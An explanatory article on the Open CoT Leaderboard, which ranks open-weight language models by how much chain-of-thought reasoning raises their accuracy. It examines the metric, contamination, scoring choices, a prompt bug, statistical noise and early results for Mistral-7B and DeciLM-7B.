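# The Open CoT Leaderboard: does chain-of-thought make a model more accurate?

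## What does the Open CoT Leaderboard measure, and why?

The Open CoT Leaderboard is a public ranking of open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Gregor Betz's project Logikon launched it in April 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. CoT stands for chain-of-thought, which means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The leaderboard ranks models by how much this raises their accuracy, the share of test questions they answer correctly, whereas most leaderboards rank models by accuracy itself. A mediocre model can therefore rank above a strong one if reasoning improves its accuracy more.

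### Answering with and without a reasoning trace

Here is a small logic question. Four people each give one talk. Theo speaks directly after Ines, Mara speaks sometime before Ines, and Karl does not speak last. Who speaks last?

In direct answering, the model gives only the name Theo. With chain-of-thought, it first writes steps such as "Ines cannot be last, because Theo follows her. Mara cannot be last, because she speaks before Ines. The third condition excludes Karl. Only Theo remains." Then it gives the same answer. The reasoning trace is the text of those steps as the model wrote it.

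The trace can help because a language model generates one word or word fragment at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. When it answers directly, the model has to apply all three conditions in the computation that produces a single name. With a trace, it can take one condition at a time and use each conclusion it has written to compute the words that follow. Mistakes in the trace also affect the words that follow. If the model wrongly writes early on that Karl must follow Theo, it may well end on Karl when it would have named Theo without any trace.

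The technique dates from 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few worked examples, with the steps written out, before each new question, and the models imitated the format. On a set of school arithmetic problems, the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model rose from about 18% to 57%. That model had 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Wei and colleagues found such gains only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. That threshold applied to the models of 2022 and no longer holds.

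Developers have since moved chain-of-thought from the prompt into training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known puzzle benchmark, describes in its test notes, *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), how these models get extra time to generate and refine their reasoning. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal benefits and took 20 to 80% more time. Other models improved modestly on average, but their answers also became more variable. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2025) found that the technique helps mainly in mathematics and symbolic reasoning. The Open CoT Leaderboard dates from just before the shift to reasoning models, when a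 tester could still switch written reasoning on or off in almost any model.

### The accuracy gain

The quantity behind the ranking is the accuracy gain, in percentage points:

accuracy gain = accuracy with the model's own reasoning trace − accuracy with direct answering

The baseline is a model's accuracy when it answers directly. In a hypothetical example, Model A answers 60% of the questions correctly when answering directly and 61% with its reasoning traces, while Model B goes from 35% to 45%. Model A is more accurate with or without traces, but Model B ranks first by accuracy gain, with 10 points to Model A's 1.

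The gain is a net figure, so on a test of 100 questions, Model B's 10 points could come from traces that corrected 10 answers and spoiled none, or from traces that corrected 25 and spoiled 15. A developer would want to know which, because in the second case the reasoning often leads the model to a wrong answer it would otherwise have avoided.

The baseline also limits the possible gain. Model A can gain at most 40 points and Model B at most 65. This doesn't change which model gained more here, because B closed about 15% of the distance to a perfect score and A only 2.5%. But a model with a baseline of 90% could never gain more than 10 points, however good its reasoning.

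Logikon's *COT-eval*, the public description of the software behind the leaderboard, treats the gain as an indicator of how effective a model's chain-of-thought is, and equates this with "the model's reasoning skill". The first claim is close to a definition, since the gain measures how much a model improves on its own baseline by writing out its reasoning. Equating that improvement with reasoning skill is a much larger claim. Model A may work out most of the questions without writing anything down, so a gain of one point does not make it the poorer reasoner.

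### The builders and what they published

Betz is a professor at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. His project, Logikon, also offers a software library that, according to Logikon, analyses the structure of arguments in plain-text reasoning traces and scores their quality, whether a language model or a person wrote them. The leaderboard instead judges traces only by whether the model answers more questions correctly with them than without them.

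Betz, under the username ggbetz, published the first results before the public launch, in *Upload results for model mistralai/Mistral-7B-v0.1*. The file, dated 2 February 2024, contains thirty accuracy figures for that model, covering five sets of multiple-choice questions on logic and reading under each of six regimes. A regime is one combination of reasoning prompt and text-generation settings. The launch post, "Introducing the Open Chain of Thought Leaderboard", followed on 23 April. Hugging Face lists it among Betz's articles and on Sebastian Cacean's profile, which suggests they wrote it together. The two were colleagues in Karlsruhe. Cacean's *Chancen von KI zur Stärkung deliberativer Kultur*, a report on how AI might strengthen public deliberation, names Betz as a leader of the project and Cacean as its manager.

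Mistral-7B, the model in that February file, has about seven billion parameters, less than a tenth of the threshold that Wei and colleagues had found two years earlier. In the summer of 2024, Betz added results for SmolLM-135M-Instruct, which has 135 million. If the old threshold still held, models this small would show gains at or below zero. Whether small models could now benefit from chain-of-thought was therefore an open question when the project began, and ranking models by gain tested this directly.

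Logikon published nearly everything an outsider would need to check the work:

- **Code.** The evaluation software is free to use and modify under the MIT licence, and the code of the website, Logikon's *open_cot_leaderboard*, is public too.
- **Results.** Open CoT Leaderboard's *cot-leaderboard-results* holds the figures model by model, and a notebook helps visitors to explore them.
- **Reasoning traces.** The software uploads the traces themselves to Hugging Face, so that a reader can look at what a model wrote and not only at its score.

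The reasoning traces are the unusual item here. Nobody could tell from accuracies alone whether a gain came from sound reasoning or from something else in the added text.

The Open CoT Leaderboard team also invited people who wanted to run evaluations to apply to join its organisation on Hugging Face. Logikon's sample script for a computing cluster requests a single graphics processor for up to twelve hours, which is moderate by the standards of the field. Betz did much of the uploading himself and was still doing so in about October 2024, when he added the model SuperNova-Medius to the leaderboard's *cot-eval-results*.

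### Helping developers choose a model

One reason for such a ranking is that people commonly use leaderboards to find the best model for a particular purpose, as Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* explains. The builders stated this leaderboard's purpose in its Hugging Face tagline, "Track, rank and evaluate open LLMs' CoT quality". In 2024 many developers were building applications in which a model reasons in writing before it answers or acts, and a ranking by plain accuracy gave them no information about the reasoning.

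The accuracy gain from chain-of-thought is a limited guide for choosing a model. A developer who wants correct answers should choose Model A, which answers 61% of questions correctly, against 45% for Model B, even though Model B ranks higher by gain.

The gain is more useful once the developer has settled on a model. Every reasoning trace takes computing time and makes the user wait. With Model A, generating a long text for every question would produce only one more correct answer per hundred, so direct answering is probably the better setting. With Model B, it would produce ten more. The gain also matters to a developer who needs written reasoning for another purpose, such as human review, and wants to know whether it will reduce accuracy.

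The standard errors in the Mistral-7B file, which express how far an accuracy could be off by chance, range from about 1.1 to 3 points depending on the set of questions. A developer who looked at only one set therefore could not tell Model A's one-point gain from no gain.

### Resisting contamination

The builders' other concern was contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, and public tests are on the web. A model that was trained on a question and its answer can get it right from memory, and its accuracy then overstates its ability. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) treats leakage and contamination as central problems in evaluating generative AI. Hugging Face faced the same problem on its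 main ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which orders models by accuracy. In 2024 it replaced the tests with harder ones that are more difficult to game, and some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. Because the new tests also differed in difficulty and content, these moves don't isolate the effect of contamination, but they do show how much a model's rank depended on the choice of test.

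The argument for the accuracy gain as a remedy is that memorising an answer does not help a model reason towards it. A memorised answer adds as much to accuracy in direct answering as it does after a reasoning trace, so it should cancel out when one subtracts the direct-answer accuracy from the accuracy with a trace.

It does not quite drop out. Suppose that a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and answers all of those correctly in both conditions. On the remaining questions its accuracy is *a* in direct answering and *b* with a reasoning trace. Then:

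accuracy with direct answering = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*

accuracy with the reasoning trace = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

accuracy gain = (1 − *c*) × (*b* − *a*)

Memorised answers raise accuracy equally with and without traces, so they cancel out of the gain, but they still shrink it in proportion to the share of the test memorised. Suppose Model B memorises a fifth of the test. Its baseline rises from 35% to 48% and its accuracy with traces from 45% to 56%, so its gain falls from 10 points to 8. Contamination therefore lowers its score by 2 points on a leaderboard for gain, whereas it would have added 13 undeserved points on one for baseline accuracy.

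So the builders' argument is partly right, because a developer cannot push a model up the ranking by training it on the answers. But contamination still distorts the result, since reasoning cannot improve accuracy on questions the model has memorised. A small gain can mean that a model reasons badly in writing, or that it had already memorised the answers. If newer models were trained on more of the web, they will tend to appear to benefit less from reasoning than they actually do.

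The calculation also assumes that memory works equally well in both conditions, which need not be true. A long trace may lead the model away from an answer that it would have recalled at once. The opposite can happen too. Publishers sell worked explanations for admission tests such as the LSAT, the American law school exam that supplied some of the leaderboard's questions. A model trained on those explanations might reproduce one as its "reasoning" and reach the right answer only that way. Here are the consequences for Model B, again with a fifth of the test memorised:

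| What happens on the memorised questions | Direct answering | With reasoning trace | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 35% | 45% | +10 |
| Model recalls the answer in both conditions | 48% | 56% | +8 |
| Model recalls the answer only in direct answering | 48% | 45% | −3 |
| Model recalls a worked explanation only while writing the trace | 35% | 56% | +21 |

The last row is the one that damages the builders' argument, because contamination there more than doubles the gain. This case is probably rarer than plain recall of answers, but no one can rule it out from the accuracies alone.

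Besides using the subtraction, Logikon says it alters the test questions because of possible contamination and computes the gain on the altered versions. The model also answers the original questions directly, and Logikon treats a drop in accuracy from the original to the altered questions as a sign of contamination. If the changes stop Model B from using half of its memorised answers, its direct accuracy is 48% on the original questions and 41.5% on the altered ones. With traces, it reaches 50.5% on the altered questions, a gain of 9 points, which is closer to the true gain of 10.

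The warning sign is weaker than the correction. In this example, the score drops by 6.5 points, only half of the 13 points that memory had added to the baseline, because the model still recalls some answers after the questions are altered, and those answers raise the scores both before and after the alteration. A contaminated model could even show no drop if it has memorised the substance of a question and not just its wording.

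## How is the accuracy gain computed?

Logikon's software, cot-eval, generates the reasoning traces itself. For scoring, it relies on the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program from the research group EleutherAI that runs standard tests on language models.

### The pipeline

Logikon describes the following steps:

1. Choose the model, the question set and the regime.
2. Alter the questions, in case the model saw the originals in training.
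3. Have the model write a reasoning trace for each altered question, and upload the traces.
4. Score the model's direct answers to the original questions.
5. Score its direct answers to the altered questions.
6. Score its answers to the altered questions with the reasoning traces added.

The accuracy gain is the model's accuracy with chain-of-thought traces minus its direct accuracy (without traces), both measured on the altered questions. The wording is the same in both runs, so any difference should come from the traces. The contamination indicator is the drop in direct accuracy from the original questions to the altered ones.

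Logikon's description does not specify the alteration. A simple one would be to reorder the answer options. In the puzzle about the four talks, Theo might move from option A to option C. A model that had memorised "the answer is A" would then get the question wrong, but one that had memorised "Theo" would still get it right.

The description also gives no values for the contamination indicator, and the indicator can't be calculated from the early result files because they lack scores on the original questions. *Upload results for model Deci/DeciLM-7B* (ggbetz, 2024), from February 2024, reports thirty direct accuracies for a seven-billion-parameter model from the company Deci, all on altered questions. The Mistral-7B file, dated about an hour earlier, contains only accuracies with traces. It is unclear whether Logikon published the indicator for any later model.

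### The five question sets

All the questions are multiple-choice, and each comes with a passage to reason about. Three of the sets come from the LSAT:

- **Reading comprehension.** The passage is a text of several paragraphs, for example on how historians dated a group of medieval maps. The question might ask which statement the writer would most likely accept.
- **Logical reasoning.** The passage is a short argument, such as "Accidents fell by a fifth after the town installed speed cameras, so the cameras prevented accidents." The question might ask which fact would weaken it. A good answer would be that a new bypass took away a third of the traffic in the same year.
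- **Analytical reasoning.** The passage sets out conditions for ordering or grouping people or things, as in the puzzle about the four talks, but usually with more people and more conditions. Kirtania, Gupta and Radhakrishna (2025), in *AR-LSAT*, describe a dataset that collects all the LSAT questions of this kind.

The other two sets are LogiQA and LogiQA 2.0. According to Codesota's *LogiQA*, LogiQA has 8,678 questions from China's civil service examinations. The leaderboard uses only a fraction of them. A typical question might state that every accountant at a firm has passed an exam and that nobody who passed it works at the branch office. The correct option would be that no accountant works at the branch office. LogiQA 2.0 is a larger, revised version with the same kind of questions. Because it builds on LogiQA, similar results on both sets are weaker confirmation than similar results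 on two unrelated tests.

The result files don't list the number of questions, but the accuracies imply it. DeciLM-7B's highest accuracy on reading comprehension, for instance, is 0.371747, which is 100 correct answers out of 269. The table gives the implied question counts, the accuracy expected from guessing, and DeciLM-7B's direct accuracy across its six regimes.

| Question set | Questions | Guessing | DeciLM-7B, direct answering | Standard error (points) |
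|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT reading comprehension | 269 | 20% | 31.2–37.2% | 2.9 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 510 | 20% | 24.3–28.6% | 2.0 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 230 | 20% | 17.4–22.2% | 2.6 |
| LogiQA | 626 | 25% | 29.1–31.5% | 1.8 |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 1,572 | 25% | 36.3–38.5% | 1.2 |

On analytical reasoning, DeciLM-7B did no better than guessing. A trace can hardly lower its accuracy there, because nearly all its correct answers were luck. The two LogiQA sets contain 2,198 of the 3,207 questions, so they would largely determine any gain that weighted every question equally. Weighting every set equally would give the 230 analytical questions as much influence as the 1,572 in LogiQA 2.0.

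### Regimes and their prompts

Logikon calls the prompt part of a regime a "prompt chain" because it can consist of several prompts in a row. For example, the model could write a plan in response to the first prompt and carry it out in response to the second.

The text-generation settings determine how the model picks each next word. One setting, the temperature, controls how often the model picks less probable words. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most probable one. Another setting is beam search, in which the software keeps several unfinished versions of the text and continues those that are most probable overall.

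Testing several regimes is sensible because a prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. In the February files, each model has six regimes, so covering all 3,207 questions takes 19,242 traces per model.

The regimes have placeholder Latin names, such as "eum-saepe" and "dolore-possimus". DeciLM-7B and Mistral-7B share none of these names, and the result files list accuracies without the reasoning prompts or generation settings used. If one model gained more than the other, a reader therefore cannot tell from these files whether both had the same prompt.

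### How the software scores an answer

Once the trace exists, the software determines the model's answer by log-likelihood scoring, without having the model write one. It gives the model a prompt with the passage, the question, the lettered options and, in the run with traces, the label "Reasoning:" followed by the trace. The prompt ends with "Answer:". The software then calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer.

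For an option made up of the words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the score is:

score = log P(*w*₁ | prompt) + log P(*w*₂ | prompt, *w*₁) + …

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a word or word fragment, given everything before it. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

Suppose that in the puzzle about the four talks, a model answering directly gives Karl a probability of 25%, Theo 20%, Ines 15% and Mara 10%. The software records Karl, which is wrong. With a good trace in the prompt, Theo's probability might rise to 70%, and the software would record Theo, the correct answer.

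The result files show three more choices that affect the scores:

- **No examples.** The prompt contains no solved questions for the model to imitate.
- **Full option texts.** The software compares the probabilities of the options' texts, not of the letters A to E.
- **No correction for length.** The software reports plain accuracy, based on the total score of each option.

The missing length correction puts long options at a disadvantage, because every additional word multiplies the probability by a number below one. For example, a three-word option whose words each have a probability of 50% has a total probability of 12.5%, while a ten-word option whose words each have a probability of 80% has a total of 10.7%. The software therefore picks the short option, even though the model assigns a higher probability to each word of the long one.

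This handicap applies with and without traces, but it may not cancel out when the gain is computed. If the trace quotes the long option, the model will usually give those words a much higher probability. At 97% per word, the ten-word option would reach 74%. Some of a measured gain could therefore come from the trace repeating the text of the right option. A trace that ends only with "so the answer is C" helps less in this way, because the model still has to connect the letter with the text.

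Log-likelihood scoring always yields a valid answer. If the model wrote freely, the software would have to find the final answer in its text, and a careless search for a capital letter could pick up an option the model had only mentioned. Such errors would affect long reasoning more than short direct answers and would distort the accuracy gain.

### The instruction that never reached the model

The prompt with traces should have opened with an instruction to answer the question, followed by "Base your answer on the reasoning below." In the February 2024 files, the model never receives these instructions. The code stores them as the prompt, but the next line is missing a plus sign, so it replaces them with the passage instead of adding the passage after them.

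The code for direct answering contains the same mistake, so both prompts begin with the passage and differ only in the trace and its label. This accidentally improves the comparison. If the instruction had been included, the prompts would have differed in that too, and part of the gain could have come from telling the model what to do.

The disadvantage is that a model may rely less on a trace without an instruction to use it, which would bring the gain closer to zero. This probably mattered little for Mistral-7B and DeciLM-7B. Both are base models, trained only to continue text, and the label "Reasoning:" before the trace already makes a continuation that fits the trace more likely. The missing instruction would be more likely to affect instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

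The February files were among the first uploads, so it matters whether Logikon later corrected the code. They are numbered 3 and 5, and the count had reached 668 by about September 2024, according to Hugging Face's page *Gregor Betz*. The builders also started a new collection of traces, cot-eval-traces-2.0, which has 3.75 million rows on Hugging Face. The new version number suggests they revised something, but they may not have repaired the prompt. If they repaired it without retesting the early models, the gains from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

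### How much of a gain could be chance?

DeciLM-7B's direct accuracy on reading comprehension ranges from 31.2% to 37.2% across regimes, or from 84 to 100 correct answers out of 269. Reasoning prompts and generation settings could not have caused this spread, because the model answered directly in every case, and the scoring involves no random choice of words. Each regime has its own file of questions, and the most likely explanation is that Logikon altered the questions differently in each. These changes seem to move the baseline by up to six points.

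The file names suggest that Logikon scores each regime's traces on that regime's own questions. If so, an alteration that makes the questions harder lowers both the baseline accuracy and the trace accuracy, and much of its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other to compute the gain. The effect would not cancel in this way if the baseline came from one regime and the trace accuracy from another.

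The standard error of 2.9 points reflects a different uncertainty. It estimates how much the accuracy might change if the test had used a different set of 269 similar questions. A measured accuracy of 35% is compatible with a true value from about 29% to 41%.

A gain is the difference between two such accuracies. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the gain on reading comprehension would be √(2.9² + 2.9²), or about 4.1 points, so a gain would have to exceed about 8 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. On LogiQA 2.0, the largest set, the threshold would be about 3.4 points.

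However, the errors aren't independent, because the model answers the same questions twice. What counts is how many answers change. Let *R* be the number of answers that the traces repair (wrong in direct answering, right with the trace), *B* the number that they break (right in direct answering, wrong with the trace), and *n* the number of questions. Then:

gain = (*R* − *B*) / *n*

standard error of the gain ≈ √(*R* + *B* − (*R* − *B*)² / *n*) / *n*

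Questions that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, don't affect the gain. Here are two hypothetical models with the same gain on the 1,572 questions of LogiQA 2.0:

| | Repaired | Broken | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 300 | 250 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 6.1 |
| Model D | 60 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 to 4.2 |

Model D's traces rarely change an answer, but the changes are usually correct, so its gain is clearly above zero. Model C's traces change more than a third of the answers, and nearly half of those changes are for the worse, so its gain is barely distinguishable from chance.

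Meincke and colleagues found that asking a model to think step by step sometimes breaks answers, causing errors on questions it would otherwise get right. They tested every question 25 times in each condition, which can distinguish a model that reliably solves a question from one that got lucky once. The February files on the leaderboard use only one trace per question in each regime, so a single repaired answer could be luck, and only the totals over many questions are informative.

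The accuracies give *R* − *B* but not *R* or *B* separately. The builders store each trace with its question, options and correct answer, so anyone with a suitable computer could download these files, score the answers again and count how many each model repaired and broke, without generating new traces.

### Choosing among six regimes

Six regimes produce six gains per question set, but ranking the models requires a single figure for each. Logikon's description explains the subtraction for one regime and gives no rule for combining several. The leaderboard's own entries are much shorter than the raw files. ggbetz's *Update leaderboard for model cookinai/LlamaReflect-8B-CoT-safetensors* added 29 lines for one model in May 2024, whereas each of the February files has 1,162. The short entries presumably condense the regimes, either by averaging them or by selecting the best, but it is not clear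 which method the builders chose.

Choosing the highest of several noisy measurements usually overstates the gain. Suppose that traces don't change a model's true accuracy, and that its six measured gains vary independently around zero. The chance that at least one is positive is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or 98%, and the highest is on average about 1.27 standard errors above zero. The standard error for reading comprehension is 4.1 points, so a model that gained nothing would show a gain of about 5 points on average.

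The real inflation would be smaller because the six regimes use largely the same questions and their errors are partly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 3.7 points instead of 5.

Picking the best of six regimes can distort the ranking even though every model gets the same six attempts, because it inflates each model's gain in proportion to its noise. If the regimes were independent, it would add about 1.9 points to the gain of Model C, whose traces change many answers, and only 0.7 points to that of Model D, so Model C would rank higher just because its traces are more erratic.

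Looking for the best regime still makes sense, because a developer would also try several prompts and keep the one that worked. To measure its gain fairly, Logikon could choose the regime on one half of the questions and compute the gain on the other half. Lucky errors in the first half would then not affect the published figure. However, using half the questions would increase the standard error by a factor of about 1.4, and on the small LSAT sets only the largest gains could then be distinguished from chance. Averaging all six regimes avoids the inflation without giving up any questions, but it measures how well a model does with a typical prompt, so a model that reasons well with only one of the six would show only a small gain.

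## Which models gained from their own reasoning?

The Open CoT Leaderboard tested open-weight models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, most of them from before reasoning models became common. A model's accuracy with its own reasoning traces depended heavily on the regime. Mistral-7B-v0.1 answered 25.9% of all questions correctly in its weakest regime and 31.2% in its strongest, a difference large enough to turn a gain into a loss. On a later test of complicated instructions, written reasoning raised the accuracy of two reasoning models by more than 20 points.

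### The models on the leaderboard

By about June 2024, the Open CoT Leaderboard had published results for models from 27 companies, research groups and individual users. Counting only the latest entry from each, at least 17 models had seven to nine billion parameters. Many were closely related. For example, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B and Hermes-2-Pro-Mistral-7B are both further-trained versions of Mistral-7B. Gains in both would be weaker evidence about language models in general than gains in two unrelated models.

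The largest model known to be on the list is Meta's Llama-3-70B, and the smallest is SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with about a five-hundredth as many parameters. One of the two contributors to the results, yakazimir, submitted the Llama figures on 14 May 2024 in *Update leaderboard for model meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-70B*, and Betz accepted them the next day. The Llama entry is for the base model and the SmolLM entry is for an instruction-tuned one, so if one gained more than the other, either size or instruction tuning could be the reason.

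Betz also tested the 1.7-billion-parameter version of SmolLM in the same week, according to Betz's Hugging Face activity page. Both versions are instruction-tuned, so this pair is a much better test of whether size matters. But both are at the bottom of the size range, where a model may be too weak to solve the questions with or without a trace.

The leaderboard probably covered about 140 models, more than those named above. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model that Betz added in about September 2024, was submission number 87 to the leaderboard, and the count later reached 142, an increase of 55. Over the same period, the raw results grew from 675 submissions to 1,118. Betz was making eight of these per model at the time, so this growth also implies about 55 more models.

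The last upload that can be matched to a model is for SuperNova-Medius, from about October 2024, and Logikon last changed the website's code at about the same time. Some testing seems to have continued, because the leaderboard's raw results grew from 1,030 submissions in January 2025 to 1,118 by March, which would be enough for eleven more models.

None of the models named in these records is a reasoning model. The one whose name most suggests it is LlamaReflect-8B-CoT, an eight-billion-parameter model that one user had adapted for chain-of-thought. OpenAI did not release the weights of o1-preview, so the leaderboard could not include it. DeepSeek-R1, the first widely used open-weight reasoning model, came out in January 2025, so one of the eleven late additions could be a reasoning model.

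By February 2025, the leaderboard's website showed a runtime error, but the result files were still online. Readers have to calculate a model's gain from two of these files, one with accuracies for direct answers and one with accuracies with reasoning traces.

Hugging Face's upload history lists both files for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which Betz ran on 28 and 29 January 2024, and for Intel's neural-chat-7b-v3-1, run on 30 January. These files are older than the February ones for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and DeciLM-7B. Each of the two January models also has a third file, labeled "orig", which indicates scores on the original questions. With that file, a reader could calculate the contamination indicator as well as the gain for both models.

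### What Mistral-7B's results show

ggbetz's February file gives Mistral-7B-v0.1's accuracy with reasoning traces in each of six regimes. The table compares these figures with the accuracy without traces of DeciLM-7B, a base model of about the same size, taken from ggbetz's other file from the same night.

| Question set | Guessing | Mistral-7B with traces, weakest regime | Strongest regime | Average of six | DeciLM-7B, direct answering, average of six |
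|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT reading comprehension | 20% | 25.7% | 33.5% | 28.5% | 34.8% |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 20% | 21.8% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 26.4% |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 20% | 17.8% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 19.9% |
| LogiQA | 25% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 26.1% | 30.4% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 25% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 30.8% | 37.2% |
| All 3,207 questions | 23.4% | 25.9% | 31.2% | 27.8% | 32.7% |

Mistral-7B gave 831 correct answers under the weakest regime and 1,001 under the strongest. The builders altered the questions separately for each regime, which also affects the scores, but probably not by this much. When DeciLM-7B answered six such versions of the test without reasoning traces, its total varied only from 1,030 to 1,073. Most of Mistral-7B's 170-answer spread therefore seems to come from the traces.

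The pattern is also consistent across question sets. The regime "dolore-possimus" has the highest accuracy on four of the five sets, and "unde-laudantium" is first or second on four. If the differences were luck, the leading regimes would change from set to set. The low-scoring regimes "quo-non" and "laboriosam-numquam" have the same number of correct answers on three sets and differ by only seven answers overall. They may be nearly the same regime, in which case fewer than six distinct regimes were tried in looking for a prompt that suited Mistral-7B.

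To turn these accuracies into gains, one has to subtract Mistral-7B's own direct accuracy, which this file does not contain. Here is what the gain would be for three possible baselines:

| Mistral-7B's direct accuracy, if it were | Gain in the weakest regime | Gain in the strongest regime |
|---|---|---|
| 23.4%, the level of guessing | +2.5 | +7.8 |
| 28.0% | −2.1 | +3.2 |
| 32.7%, the same as DeciLM-7B's | −6.8 | −1.5 |

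If Mistral-7B answered directly about as well as DeciLM-7B, its traces made it less accurate in all six regimes. Such a loss is plausible for a base model, which may drift off the question or settle on a wrong option early in the trace. But models of the same size can differ by several points, so DeciLM-7B's accuracy is only a rough substitute for Mistral-7B's missing baseline.

If Mistral-7B's baseline were between 25.9% and 31.2%, the model would gain from chain-of-thought in one regime and lose in another. A developer who tried only "laboriosam-numquam" might then conclude that it should answer directly, and one who tried only "dolore-possimus" might conclude the opposite.

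### Why a gain near the level of guessing says little

Analytical reasoning was the hardest set for both models. Guessing gives 20% on these questions. Mistral-7B averaged 19.5% with its reasoning traces in five of its six regimes, and DeciLM-7B averaged 19.9% without traces.

A model that guesses on all 230 questions, both with and without reasoning traces, will get about 46 right each time, but not the same 46. On average, the traces will seem to correct 37 wrong answers and spoil 37 right ones. These numbers vary by chance, which gives the gain in accuracy a standard error of about 3.7 points. Such a model could therefore easily show a gain or loss of 5 points.

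A result of zero is no more informative at this level, because it could mean that the model reasons badly or that the questions are too hard for it with or without chain-of-thought.

The sixth regime, "dolore-possimus", did better. With its traces, Mistral-7B answered 65 of the 230 questions correctly, or 28.3%. A model that guessed would reach 65 about once in 600 attempts. The chance that at least one of six regimes would reach 65 by guessing is about 1%, which is the fairer figure because this regime was the best of the six. So these traces probably contained some useful reasoning.

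Even then, the model solved few of the questions. If it works out a share *s* of them and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is:

accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 20%

An accuracy of 28.3% corresponds to *s* = 10%, or about 24 questions. The other 41 correct answers would be luck.

This affects the whole leaderboard because so many of its models had seven billion parameters. For a model of this size from early 2024, a gain on LogiQA 2.0 or reading comprehension is better evidence than a gain on analytical reasoning, where a model must first score above chance. The analytical questions become informative only for stronger models.

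### Which questions benefit from reasoning

The leaderboard covers many models but only five sets of questions, all on logic and reading. Sprague et al. tested only 14 models, but on 20 datasets from many fields, and also combined the results of more than 100 earlier papers. Their study is therefore a better guide to which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought, while the leaderboard may be a better guide to which models do.

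Their clearest result comes from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to physics. Chain-of-thought improved accuracy when the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, which is a crude marker of calculation. Otherwise, accuracy was almost identical with and without it.

To find out why, Sprague et al. divided problem-solving into planning and execution. In the puzzle about the four talks, planning means turning the text into precise conditions, such as "Theo's position is Ines's position plus one". Execution means working through the possible orders until only one remains. Much of the gain from chain-of-thought came from better execution. Models did even better when a symbolic solver, a program that applies formal rules without error, carried out the execution for them.

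By this account, chain-of-thought should help most on the leaderboard's analytical questions, which require a model to track many combinations of conditions. It should help least on reading comprehension, where few steps remain once the model has understood the passage.

Mistral-7B's results fit this only loosely. Its average with traces is higher than DeciLM-7B's average without them only on analytical reasoning (20.9% against 19.9%), and it is more than 6 points lower on reading comprehension. The one-point lead could easily be due to chance, however, and the comparison is between two different models. The stronger hint is again the "dolore-possimus" regime, which beat DeciLM-7B's best direct accuracy on analytical reasoning by 6 points but stayed below DeciLM-7B's average on the other four sets.

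The match may also depend on the size of the model. A trace helps with execution only if the model carries out most steps correctly. If each step is right 95% of the time, a chain of ten is right about 60% of the time. At 80% per step, that falls to 11%, and a good guess would be more accurate. Strong models could therefore gain the most on analytical questions, while weak models gain almost nothing on them.

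### Does instruction tuning increase the gain?

Instruction tuning probably helps a model gain from its own reasoning, because a base model prompted to reason step by step may continue with something else entirely. The leaderboard is suitable for testing this, since it includes the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 and several instruction-tuned models built on it.

Such a test needs care because instruction tuning also changes the baseline. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) examines 18 open-weight models on 21 standard language tasks. It varies the strength of the instruction tuning with a factor λ, where λ = 1 gives the full instruction-tuned model and lower values give a model closer to its base model. The prompts include solved examples.

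For all 18 models, the best value of λ was below 1. At that value, models were a few percentage points more accurate than both their base and fully tuned versions, so full instruction tuning seems to reduce accuracy somewhat on tasks of this kind. But the fully tuned models did consistently and clearly better than the most accurate versions on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow open-ended instructions. For the larger models, there was often a value below 1 that lowered the AlpacaEval score little or not at all.

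This matters for the accuracy gain because a lower baseline raises it. Here is a hypothetical base model and two instruction-tuned versions of it:

| | Direct answering | With reasoning trace | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 36% | 37% | +1 |
| Tuned version E | 33% | 37% | +4 |
| Tuned version F | 36% | 40% | +4 |

Both tuned versions gain 3 points more than the base model. Version F does so because its traces lead to more correct answers. Version E is no more accurate with traces than the base model, and its gain is larger only because it became worse at answering directly. A ranking by gain places E and F equally, although only F's tuning helps someone who wants correct answers.

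The results in *Improving Instruct Models for Free* don't carry over directly to the leaderboard. The paper's prompts include solved examples, which show a base model what kind of answer to give and so remove one of its main disadvantages. The leaderboard provides no examples, but it scores answers by log-likelihood, so a base model is at a disadvantage there mainly while it writes the trace. Instruction-tuned models could therefore gain more on the leaderboard even if base models did better in a test with examples.

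### Results for reasoning models

Meincke and colleagues found only marginal benefits from asking reasoning models to reason. These models already reason before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it, so the study measured the effect of an additional request and did not compare reasoning with direct answering. The small benefits therefore don't show that written reasoning no longer matters much.

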